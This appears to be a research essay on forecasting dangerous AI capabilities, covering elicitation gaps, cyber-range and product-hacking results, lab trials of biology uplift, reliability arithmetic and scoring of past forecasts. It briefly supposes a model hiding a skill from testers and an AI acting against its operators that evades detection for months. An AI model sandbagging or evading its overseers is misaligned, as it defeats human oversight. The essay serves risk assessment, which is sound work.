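Working in odds keeps the result below 100%. The claim is reasonable only if the ceiling is below the success rate in the forecast. If testers saw no successes in n independent tasks, they should use 3/n as the measured rate, which is roughly the highest true rate compatible with seeing none, at 95% confidence.

Comparing scores under the two memory settings on ARC-AGI-3 gives an idea of g, although those scores measure efficiency and are not strictly success rates. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, which multiplied its odds by about 4. Gemini 4 Argon's odds rose by a factor of about 39. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 98.6%, which multiplied its odds by about 42.

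A model that fails all 100 tasks in a test could still have a true success rate of 3%. The ceiling is then 11% with g = 4 and 55% with g = 40. A forecaster who had only the GPT-5.6 Sol result would have put Astra's ceiling at 87%, which was too low. Using Astra's factor for GPT-5.6 Sol would have given 86%, far above the 38.3% that OpenAI measured. When the claim is that a model cannot do something dangerous, setting the ceiling too high usually does less harm than setting it too low, so the rule uses the largest known factor rather than the average.

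When a forecast extends a trend, the margin may be easier to express as time. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) studied techniques for improving a finished model, such as better prompts and tools. They estimated that most of these techniques improved it more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that corresponds to about 8 to 16 months, and the forecaster would treat the tested model as that much newer. The trend may already include some of these gains, since testers also get better at elicitation over time, so adding the full margin would count them twice.

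The biggest weakness of the rule is the choice of g. People are more likely to publish a large gap than a small one, and a factor measured on puzzle games may be wrong for biology. The right value also depends on how thoroughly the testers worked, and g should be close to 1 if they have already used good tools, good memory settings and fine-tuning. It should be very large if the model might be hiding a skill, because a few demonstrations could then restore the skill completely. If the model lacks the knowledge and the knowledge is hard to find, a factor from cases of hidden skill is probably too large.

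The rule can also go badly wrong on long tasks. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of succeeding at each step of a 32-step attack, with no retries. Multiplying the odds at each step by 4 raises that chance to 94%. The chance of finishing the attack rises from 0.08% to 14%, which is a more than 200-fold increase in the odds. A forecaster who measured g on single steps should therefore apply it to each step before calculating the chance of finishing.

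## Carrying a test result over to real conditions

A forecaster who knew exactly how the next model would score on every existing test would still be unsure what it could do in the world. Tests sample tasks from some distribution T, while the forecast is about the real tasks, Q. The model has to generalize from its training data, P, to T, and the forecaster then has to judge from the result on T how the model would do on Q. Astra's ExploitBench result fell from 100% to 39% when OpenAI used newer flaws and stricter scoring, and a real attack or laboratory differs from a test in more ways than these two changes.

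| What changes | Why tests usually leave it out | Sense of generalization it strains |
|---|---|---|
| Active opposition | Human defenders are expensive and make results hard to repeat | Out-of-distribution transfer, because defenders react in ways that practice tasks lack |
| Unclear goals | A program can only check a goal that someone has stated exactly | Compositional, because the model has to choose and order its own sub-goals |
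| Physical work | It is slow, costly and sometimes hazardous | Out-of-distribution transfer, from text to hands and equipment |
| No automatic grading | Grading by experts takes time | Few-shot adaptation, because nothing tells the model which attempts worked |
| Cost of failure | Testers reset the system after each run | In-distribution generalization, because even familiar steps have to succeed nearly every time |

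Developers can shrink some of these differences through training, for example by adding simulated defenders to their practice networks.

### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in April 2026, AISI consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and built a series of harder ranges. The hardest was Zero Energy. Constantin reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The network follows many of the practices that security advisers recommend and, unlike earlier ranges, has no deliberately planted entry point.

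| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, so that run doesn't count as a failure.

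GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on this network, so its true success rate there is above 78%, at 95% confidence. But twelve runs on one network are still a sample of one network. If Zero Energy were a random draw from all networks hardened to its standard, this result would be compatible, at the same confidence, with the model being able to break into only 5% of them. The real share is probably much higher, since capable people had tried to leave no way into Zero Energy. That conclusion rests on a judgement about how typical Zero Energy is, however, and more runs on it would not test that judgement.

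Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network. The absence of a security team, the disabled safeguards, and the head start from the set-up error each matter for a different forecast. The disabled safeguards matter for forecasting what customers can do with the public version, but much less for forecasting what someone could do by stealing the model or later downloading an open-weight model of equal strength.

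The head start matters because it may have replaced a step that a real attacker would have to complete. If the models would have managed that step half the time, their success rate from a normal start would have been about 50% instead of 100%. That difference would matter little to an attacker who could try again. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, so if it had the same extra access, the access was not enough by itself. AISI could find out how much the head start mattered by correcting the error and repeating the runs.

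The missing defenders are the hardest condition to allow for. Suppose a company's security team has the same chance of finding and removing an intruder in every hour, and takes T hours on average. An attack that lasts t hours then goes unnoticed with probability

e^(−t/T)

With a T of 24 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack would go unnoticed 53% of the time and GPT-6 Astra's 17% of the time. The two models look equally good on an unwatched network, but against this team GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed about three times as often because it is faster. The formula is crude, because defenders respond more to suspicious actions than to elapsed time, and a model that tried to avoid detection might work more slowly.

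Irregular's results suggest caution here. GPT-6 Astra did hardly any better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's tests of evading detection, so whatever helped it get through Zero Energy had apparently not made it much better at avoiding detection.

### Real products

FrontierCyber, Irregular's set of 226 challenges, removes one difference between T and Q because its targets are software and hardware products that people use. As in Zero Energy, nobody had planted a flaw in them.

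| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra found several previously unreported flaws. One let it run its own code on a widely used open-source database server and affected several versions of the software, including the latest. Another let an app on an up-to-date mobile device change or delete text messages without permission. These are real-world results, so they support a "can" claim about such products without any step from T to Q, except in the few cases where Irregular had switched off a protection.

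The Elite result is harder to use. Irregular sorted the challenges by expected difficulty, but GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well at the first three levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The levels evidently don't measure difficulty for a model very well, so a forecaster can't extend the scores from Easy to Hard to guess when a model will solve an Elite challenge. Irregular also doesn't say how many Elite challenges there were. No successes on 50 challenges would put the true success rate below about 6%, but no successes on five would be compatible with a rate of up to 45%.

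GPT-6 Astra broke into a hardened network every time but solved only 38% of the FrontierCyber challenges. One likely reason is that a network offers many possible ways in. If there are 20 independent routes and a model has a 10% chance of completing each, it has an 88% chance of completing at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). A FrontierCyber challenge sets an objective on one product, so it offers fewer routes. Forecasters should therefore be wary of inferring that a company is safe because each of its main products has separately resisted a model's attacks.

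### A virology test and a laboratory

In biology, researchers have measured performance both on tests and in real conditions. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about problems that arise in virology experiments. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and beat 94% of the experts.

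*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people without training could use this knowledge. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did coding tasks. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, slightly better than the experts. Over all the tasks, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to a little over 17% with them, or about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

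Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, then studied the question in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with the internet alone or with the internet and the best models of summer 2025, without the models' safety filters. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

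| Outcome | With models | Without | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all written and coding tasks | About 17% | About 5% | 4.16 in odds (2.63–6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues, all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells only | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Hong and colleagues, estimate for a typical task | n/a | n/a | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

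With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models seemed to help with partial progress. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and its participants successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

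The trial is more informative about large effects. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that safety studies should aim to rule out the smallest effect that would be worrying, such as a fivefold improvement. The interval for the three core tasks ends at 2.62, so it excludes a fivefold improvement for these novices and models.

An earlier trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory provides weak evidence in the same direction. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues gave employees with no laboratory experience a basic exercise in modifying bacteria (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes the trial as a pilot with five people in each group and a trend in favour of AI help that was too weak to establish an effect.

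Experts on these risks had expected the models to help more than they did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of the larger trial. The median forecast was 12% success without models and 27% with them. Virologists knew the most about the work but were furthest off in predicting how people new to it would do, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, forecast 8% and 16%.

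### Where the help gets lost

A novice who succeeds because of a model's help has to get through three stages, and help can fail at each:

P(success through the model's help) = P(good advice) × P(novice uses it, given good advice) × P(hands carry it out, given both)

A written test given to a model alone measures only the first factor. Experts write its questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask.

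Many people attributed the laboratory result to tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. Much of laboratory skill is of this kind. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that seeing a technique helped more than reading about it. But more than half of the novices without models managed to grow cells, a task that was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

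*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis for SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. A model could thus beat most virologists on a written test and still mislead a beginner who brought it an open-ended problem. Choosing the correct statements from a list is a different task from producing a complete design, and success at the first did not carry over to the second.

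Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices assisted by the same kind of models. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%, so the novices reached only about half the models' score even without having to handle equipment. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. However, participants who used the models more were no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

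A forecast depends heavily on which factor was the bottleneck. A lack of manual skill might persist through several generations of models. Bad advice should become less common as models improve, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models gave more accurate advice on the same kind of problem. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on multi-step digital tasks that combine biology with programming, found that leading models already match or exceed human experts. An agent that completes the design work by itself also leaves less for a novice to misunderstand.

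The 2025 trial is therefore weak evidence that 2027 models cannot help novices in a laboratory. After seeing its results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of the model group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They had good reason to lower their forecasts, but they did so before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis, and may have lowered them too far.

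The trial was also easier than real misuse in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants worked on separate tasks without combining them into a whole project. Real novices would have to get the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks themselves. But they could also work for longer than eight weeks, study at home and get better at using the models.

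### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Trials of this kind can't keep up with new models. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. This is the case for the regression proposed in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, which would predict uplift from benchmark scores. Uplift here is the ratio

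U = performance with the model / performance without it

In the results above, U depends heavily on the task. It is 5.4 for Zhang and colleagues' virology scores and 0.79 for Hong and colleagues' main outcome, even though both studies used models from about the same period with similar benchmark scores. A regression fitted to written tasks would have predicted a large benefit in the laboratory, so predicting laboratory uplift requires fitting the weights to laboratory trials.

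There are far too few of those. Participants in the large trial could switch freely between models from three companies, so the trial provides only one value of U for the whole group of models. The Los Alamos pilot adds a second, but even a regression with a single benchmark and an intercept would fit two data points exactly.

Written uplift studies are more common but noisy. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists two in which Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. The first, in the report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, measured a U of 2.1 for that model. The later study measured 1.5 for the same model and 1.7 for its successor, Sonnet 4. The two measurements of Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore differed more than the two models did within the later study.

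The regression's inputs are also a problem, because predicted uplift stops rising as benchmark scores approach 100%, even if real uplift keeps rising. METR notes that models now outperform experts on most of the biology benchmarks. At present, the regression may be useful for deciding which models most need a human trial, which is part of its intended use, but low predicted uplift is not a good reason to skip one.

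### Code that passes its tests

Software can be graded automatically with tests, but a program's maintainers also apply standards that the tests don't cover. In METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests on 38% of attempts, but none of the code that METR reviewed was ready for the projects to accept. Common faults were missing documentation, poor code quality and too few tests written by the model.

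In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers reviewed patches by models from mid-2024 to late 2025 and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. This estimate allows for maintainers being inconsistent and sometimes rejecting good human work. However, the models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would get comments and revise the patch. The gap between passing the tests and being accepted may be smaller for models that can revise their patches after feedback, and for the stronger models of late 2026.

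A gap between passing tests and being accepted by maintainers can make a time horizon much shorter. Suppose maintainers accept two-thirds of passing patches at every task length. A model then has to pass the tests 75% of the time for half of its patches to be accepted. With the slope β of 0.6 from METR's software tasks, this makes the 50% horizon about 3.6 times shorter, or 1.8 doublings. If maintainers accept only half of passing patches, every patch has to pass the tests for the model to reach 50%, and the horizon shrinks to almost nothing.

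Forecasts of how soon AI will automate AI research should allow for this, since researchers have to build on one another's code. Forecasts of cyberattacks need a much smaller correction. An attacker cares only whether the code works, which a program can usually check, and not whether it is well documented.

### Best and reliable performance

A single score also doesn't distinguish what a model can do at its best from what it does every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, on repeated tries and on close variants of each question. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get five in a row right about 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). Most of the errors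 came from misreading images, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

If a model succeeds with probability p on each of k independent attempts, then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

P(success every time) = p^k

If each of ten independent attempts has a 50% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 99.9% and the chance that all ten succeed is 0.1%. Raising the success rate to 90% hardly changes the first figure but lifts the second to 35%. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on Irregular's set of long attack scenarios was 59%, yet it solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. A forecaster needs to know whether the danger depends on succeeding once or succeeding reliably.

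### Dangers that need one success

An attacker looking for an unknown flaw in popular software needs to succeed only once. The attacker can work in private on a copy of the program, check each attempt automatically, and use a working attack against many victims. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries may therefore be dangerous if each try costs a few dollars.

Breaking into one particular company is different, because a failed attempt can alert it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, leads to the attacker's being caught and shut out with probability c, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. The chance of eventual success is

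s / (s + c)

With an s of 5% and a c of 1%, the attacker eventually gets in 83% of the time. If better monitoring raises c to 20%, this falls to 20%. Low reliability therefore gives a company little protection if it rarely notices failed attacks, and considerably more if it usually notices them. Criminals who would accept any of a thousand companies as a target can move on to the next when one stops them.

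Making a pathogen also takes only one success somewhere in the world, but each attempt is slow and the result is hard to check. If 50 novices each had the 5.2% success rate of Hong and colleagues' model group, and their attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 93%. It would be higher at the 6.6% rate of the group without models. To estimate the total risk, a forecaster therefore needs the absolute success rate and the number of people trying, while U measures only how much the models contribute. The success rate for a whole project would be much lower than either group's rate, because the trial left out several of the hardest parts.

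Reliability matters most when a single mistake can end the operation. An AI system acting against its operators' wishes might have to stay hidden from them for months. If it had a 99% chance of avoiding detection each day, it would last 90 days only 40% of the time. At 99.9% a day, it would last 91% of the time. A one-day test would need thousands of runs to tell those two systems apart with confidence.

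## Finding the assumption that decides the forecast

Most forecasts of dangerous capabilities rest on assumptions about several kinds of generalization, and experts can spend a long time arguing about one that hardly affects the forecast. To find the assumption that matters most, a forecaster can write the forecast as a formula, vary each assumption over its plausible range, and see how much the result changes.

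### Three routes to a skill

Suppose the question is whether some model will show a particular skill in tests by a given date. Let t be the chance that developers train on that kind of task directly and succeed. If they don't, g is the chance that the skill transfers from other training. If that fails too, a is the chance that someone brings the skill about with examples, a manual or fine-tuning. The chance that the skill arrives by any route is then

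P = t + (1 − t)(g + (1 − g)a)

With illustrative values of t = 0.7, g = 0.3 and a = 0.5, P is 0.895. If the forecaster then decides that this skill never transfers, g becomes 0 and P falls only to 0.85. But if no developer will train on the task, so that t = 0, the same change in g lowers P from 0.65 to 0.5.

The reason is easier to see if one writes down the chance that the skill does not arrive:

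1 − P = (1 − t)(1 − g)(1 − a)

Because all three routes have to fail, a change in g changes P by that amount times (1 − t)(1 − a), which is 0.15 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. In the first case, moving g from 0 ("skills never transfer") to 1 ("they always do") would add only 15 percentage points to P.

A dangerous task usually needs several skills, and each has its own P. If developers are almost certain to train on all but one of these skills, the forecast depends mainly on the remaining one. A forecaster should therefore look for the skill with the lowest t before arguing about transfer in general.

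### Adding composition and real conditions

Having the skills is not enough. Let c be the chance that the model can combine them into the whole operation, and w the chance that success in tests holds up in the world. The forecast is

F = P · c · w

The next table starts from t = 0.7, g = 0.3, a = 0.5, c = 0.6 and w = 0.5, which gives an F of 27%. It then varies one assumption at a time. All values and ranges are illustrative.

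| Assumption | Range | F at the low end | F at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training (t) | 0.5–0.9 | 25% | 29% |
| Transfer (g) | 0.1–0.6 | 26% | 28% |
| Adaptation (a) | 0.2–0.8 | 25% | 29% |
| Steps combine (c) | 0.3–0.9 | 13% | 40% |
| Tests hold in the world (w) | 0.2–0.8 | 11% | 43% |

Suppose a company would tighten its security if it put the chance above 20%. New evidence about c or w could change that decision, but changing t, g or a within these ranges would not. The company should therefore spend its testing budget on long attacks and realistic conditions. The values of t, g and a matter less because each route can make up for another, whereas c and w both have to be high.

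### When the assumptions move together

The formula for P is exact if g means the chance of transfer given that direct training has failed, and a means the chance of adaptation given that both direct training and transfer have failed. People usually estimate each route separately instead and multiply, which assumes that the routes are independent.

Often they aren't, because the same shortage can block all three. Suppose good practice data for some skill are equally likely to be plentiful or scarce. If they are plentiful, t = 1, g = 0.5 and a = 0.9. If they are scarce, t = 0.4, g = 0.1 and a = 0.1. The averages are the same as before, but P falls from 0.895 to 0.757, so the chance that the skill fails to arrive rises from about one in ten to one in four.

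Multiplying by c and w also assumes they are independent, but the resulting error is in the opposite direction. If c and w are equally likely to be 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.3 and 0.2, their averages are 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.30, but their product averages 0.39. A model that has practised whole operations under realistic conditions would probably do well on both. It would also have learned the skill through direct training, so a careful forecaster would estimate c and w separately for each route to the skill.

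Varying one assumption at a time can miss links between assumptions. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimated the risk that individuals or very small groups deliberately start an epidemic. With the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus raised to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. With only the share who would try raised, to one in a million, they stayed below 33,000. Raising both shares took expected deaths above 100,000. The two could rise together, because people may become more willing to try something once a model makes it easier.

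### Two published analyses

Righetti multiplies six factors: the number of people of each type, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would get past the practical obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. The central estimate is a 0.15% annual chance of such an epidemic. It rises to 1.05% if AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, before any safeguards.

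Part of that increase comes from Righetti's assumption that expecting a better chance of success would double the share of graduates and of the general public who would try. With those shares unchanged, the report's central values would give an annual chance of about 0.6% to 0.7%.

Even perfect knowledge of what AI models can do would leave most of the uncertainty about deaths in place. The 90% interval for the number of capable people runs from 23,000 to 405,000, a factor of about 18. The rate at which wet-laboratory biologists would try spans a factor of 100, and so does the number of deaths in an epidemic. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and mostly gave similar medians, but they had seen Righetti's own estimates first.

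*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each estimates annual economic damage from the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. Experts estimated how these factors would change as AI systems solved harder tasks on two benchmarks. In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of the time already raised the estimated damage.

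Murray and colleagues then measured how much each of the four factors contributed to the uncertainty about the total, and found that all contributed to a similar degree. So a sensitivity analysis will not always find one assumption that decides the forecast. When it doesn't, settling one dispute should make a forecaster only modestly more confident.

Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine models, and language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for the others. On the one model that both groups assessed, the human experts' ranges had longer tails when the assumed AI capability was higher, but the simulated experts' ranges did not. This affects the result because a range that is too narrow can make an important assumption seem unimportant.

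Murray and colleagues also treat each stage of an attack as either a success or a failure. This leaves out partial failures, such as getting in but leaving traces, which can make later stages harder. Their method also leaves out most of what defenders would do in response.

### Three dangers compared

The same formula gives different results for different dangers. The next table applies it to three forecasts: that a model will break into a well-defended company while its security team is watching, that a model will enable a novice to do all the work of making a pathogen, and that a model will carry out a substantial AI research project without human direction. The numbers are again illustrative, with ranges in brackets.

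| | Cyberattack | Biological weapon | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do developers train on it? | Yes, or on closely related work | They train on general biology, and some filter out hazardous material | Yes, on programming and machine-learning engineering |
| Can a program check success? | Mostly | Written answers yes, laboratory work no | Parts of it, such as whether code runs faster |
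| Direct training (t) | 0.9 (0.7–1) | 0.1 (0–0.3) | 0.95 (0.8–1) |
| Transfer (g) | 0.4 (0.1–0.7) | 0.4 (0.1–0.7) | 0.5 (0.2–0.8) |
| Adaptation (a) | 0.5 (0.2–0.8) | 0.4 (0.1–0.7) | 0.5 (0.2–0.8) |
| Steps combine (c) | 0.8 (0.6–0.95) | 0.5 (0.2–0.8) | 0.4 (0.1–0.8) |
| Tests hold in the world (w) | 0.5 (0.2–0.8) | 0.2 (0.02–0.5) | 0.6 (0.4–0.8) |
| Forecast at central values | 39% | 7% | 24% |
| Forecast as transfer varies | 38–39% | 5–8% | 24% throughout |
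| Widest assumption | Tests hold: 16–62% | Tests hold: 1–17% | Steps combine: 6–47% |

Someone with different ranges may get a different result, and would at least know which range to argue about.

For cyberattacks, whether Mythos Preview's skill came from practice or transfer hardly affects this forecast. Developers have good reason to train models on security work, so the skill is likely to arrive either way. It is less clear how models will fare against defenders, because AISI's hardest range had none. A forecaster would therefore learn more from watching a model attack a practice network staffed by defenders than from another score on an undefended one.

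In biology, transfer and adaptation matter more because direct training is unlikely. Each can move the forecast by about three points, nearly half its central value. Filtering lowers t, though people may still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. But the assumption with the widest range is again whether results on written tests hold in a laboratory. The one large laboratory trial found little benefit from mid-2025 models.

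AI research is unusual because the people who build the models also do the research, so they can supply practice tasks and judge the results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that the tasks in RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of AI research engineering, are much cleaner than real research. They give clear feedback and involve little parallel work, while a real project may involve millions of lines of code. A model could do well on every such task and still fail to choose a question, notice that an experiment has gone wrong or decide what to try next. The range on c is wide partly because METR found that models were weaker on judgement than on automatically scored tasks.

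### Dangers that nobody trains for

In all three examples, someone has already named the danger and written tests for it. Transfer matters most for dangers that nobody has thought of. No developer trains on them, so t = 0. Nobody tries to elicit them with examples or fine-tuning either, so a is close to zero at first. The formula then reduces to P = g, and the forecast depends only on transfer.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that developers could train models with dangerous skills, such as deception or weapons design, without meaning to. This could plausibly happen because almost any training task rewards better reasoning, even if the task doesn't work quite as its designers intended. A model that carries a bad habit into an unfamiliar setting can also often correct it, because its code doesn't run or its plan fails.

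Companies hope to be warned by precursors, weaker skills that should appear before the dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that evaluators should state the assumptions behind this hope, including that the dangerous skill requires the precursor and that the gap in training compute between the two is large enough for testers to catch the precursor in time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes how both assumptions can fail. A third factor may produce the two skills together, or the dangerous one may arrive without the expected precursor. The paper adds that thorough testing could still detect a sudden new skill that people might misuse, but that only helps if someone thinks to test for it.

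Quantitative risk models don't fill this gap. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. As far as anyone knows, this doesn't happen now, so the baseline is zero attackers and zero attempts, and the models can't apply a percentage increase to it. They say entirely new kinds of attack would need a different method.

Small chances also add up. If there were 50 such unlisted dangers, each with an independent 2% chance of arising through transfer, the chance that at least one would arise is 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). But they may well not be independent. If one general ability governs them all, they might all arise together or not at all, and the chance of any arising could then be as low as 2%.

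This argument is sound, but it doesn't supply a value for g, so someone who fears unlisted dangers can choose almost any number. Developers could roughly estimate g by testing every new model on a few dozen harmless skills kept out of training as far as possible. If models kept acquiring those skills anyway, forecasters would have a reason to expect unplanned dangerous skills too. If models rarely acquired them, most of the danger would lie in what developers choose to train on.

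### How past forecasts turned out

Since late 2024, forecasters have made enough dated predictions to check which assumptions failed. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gives statistical forecasts made in February 2025. AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025, mainly its followers on X and newsletter readers, and Epoch AI scored their median answers. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 top general forecasters for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own.

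| Source | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% at the end of 2025 |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Cybench, January 2026 | 66% | 82% at the end of 2025 |
| Pimpale and colleagues | RE-Bench, January 2026 | 0.73 | 1.13 at the end of 2025 |
| Epoch AI | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Epoch AI | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
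| Epoch AI | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's biological and related risk level rises to High in 2025 | 30% chance | It did |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test | After 2030, for most | April 2025 |
| Parry and colleagues | Novices with models complete three laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% |
| Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
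| Todd, on most forecasters | METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Todd, on AI researchers | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

SWE-bench Verified tests software repair, Cybench uses tasks from hacking competitions, and FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems. A score of 1 on RE-Bench means performance on par with human experts.

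#### The cyber forecasts that came out too low

To forecast benchmark scores, Pimpale and colleagues first extended the trend in the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert the projected ratings into scores. This method assumes that one general ability drives all the benchmarks and that it keeps growing steadily. The researchers warned that the forecasts could be too low because of the new reasoning models.

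Those models can't by themselves explain the pattern of errors. If general ability had simply grown faster than expected, the predicted software score should also have been too low, but it was slightly too high. But the software benchmark may have hit a ceiling. Epoch AI reports that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's questions are probably flawed, and that all the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the questions.

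Better elicitation could also explain the cyber miss. Pimpale and colleagues predicted 55% on Cybench with simple software around the model and 66% with the best available software, a much smaller gap than on software repairs. They thought people had put far less effort into getting good results on Cybench. Alternatively, developers may have begun to train directly on security tasks. Rerunning early-2025 models with later software would help separate these explanations. If their scores rose a lot, the forecast had underestimated elicitation. Otherwise, the newer models must have been better, through either security training or general improvement.

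The 421 survey respondents missed Cybench by even more. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations they gave and concluded that many had not extended the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high cyber scores because these would attract scrutiny. That second mistake was about how companies behave, not how models generalize.

How accurate past forecasts look depends on which ones people cite. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee that the latest models' cyber abilities were in line with long-term trends. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. As evidence, Meserole cited the forecast of 87% on SWE-bench Verified and called it "largely on point", since leading models scored about 80% in early 2026. That is fair for software, but the paper that made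 this forecast also made a cyber forecast that was much too low.

Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach 90% on Cybench in December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Mythos Preview scored 100% that month, at the early edge of the interval. AISI's cyber trend also failed to predict that model. The software forecast therefore doesn't support Meserole's conclusion about cyber.

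#### Biology, with errors in both directions

Most respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the written test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so within months of the survey. The experts probably misjudged what models could already do, or thought practical troubleshooting was too far from anything a model could learn from text. A wrong growth rate is a less likely explanation, because the error was more than five years and showed up so quickly. The survey can't be used to tell which of the first two mistakes the experts made, since nobody had an established trend on the test to extend.

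In the laboratory trial, where forecasters expected too much of the models, the assumption that failed was about carrying knowledge over to real conditions.

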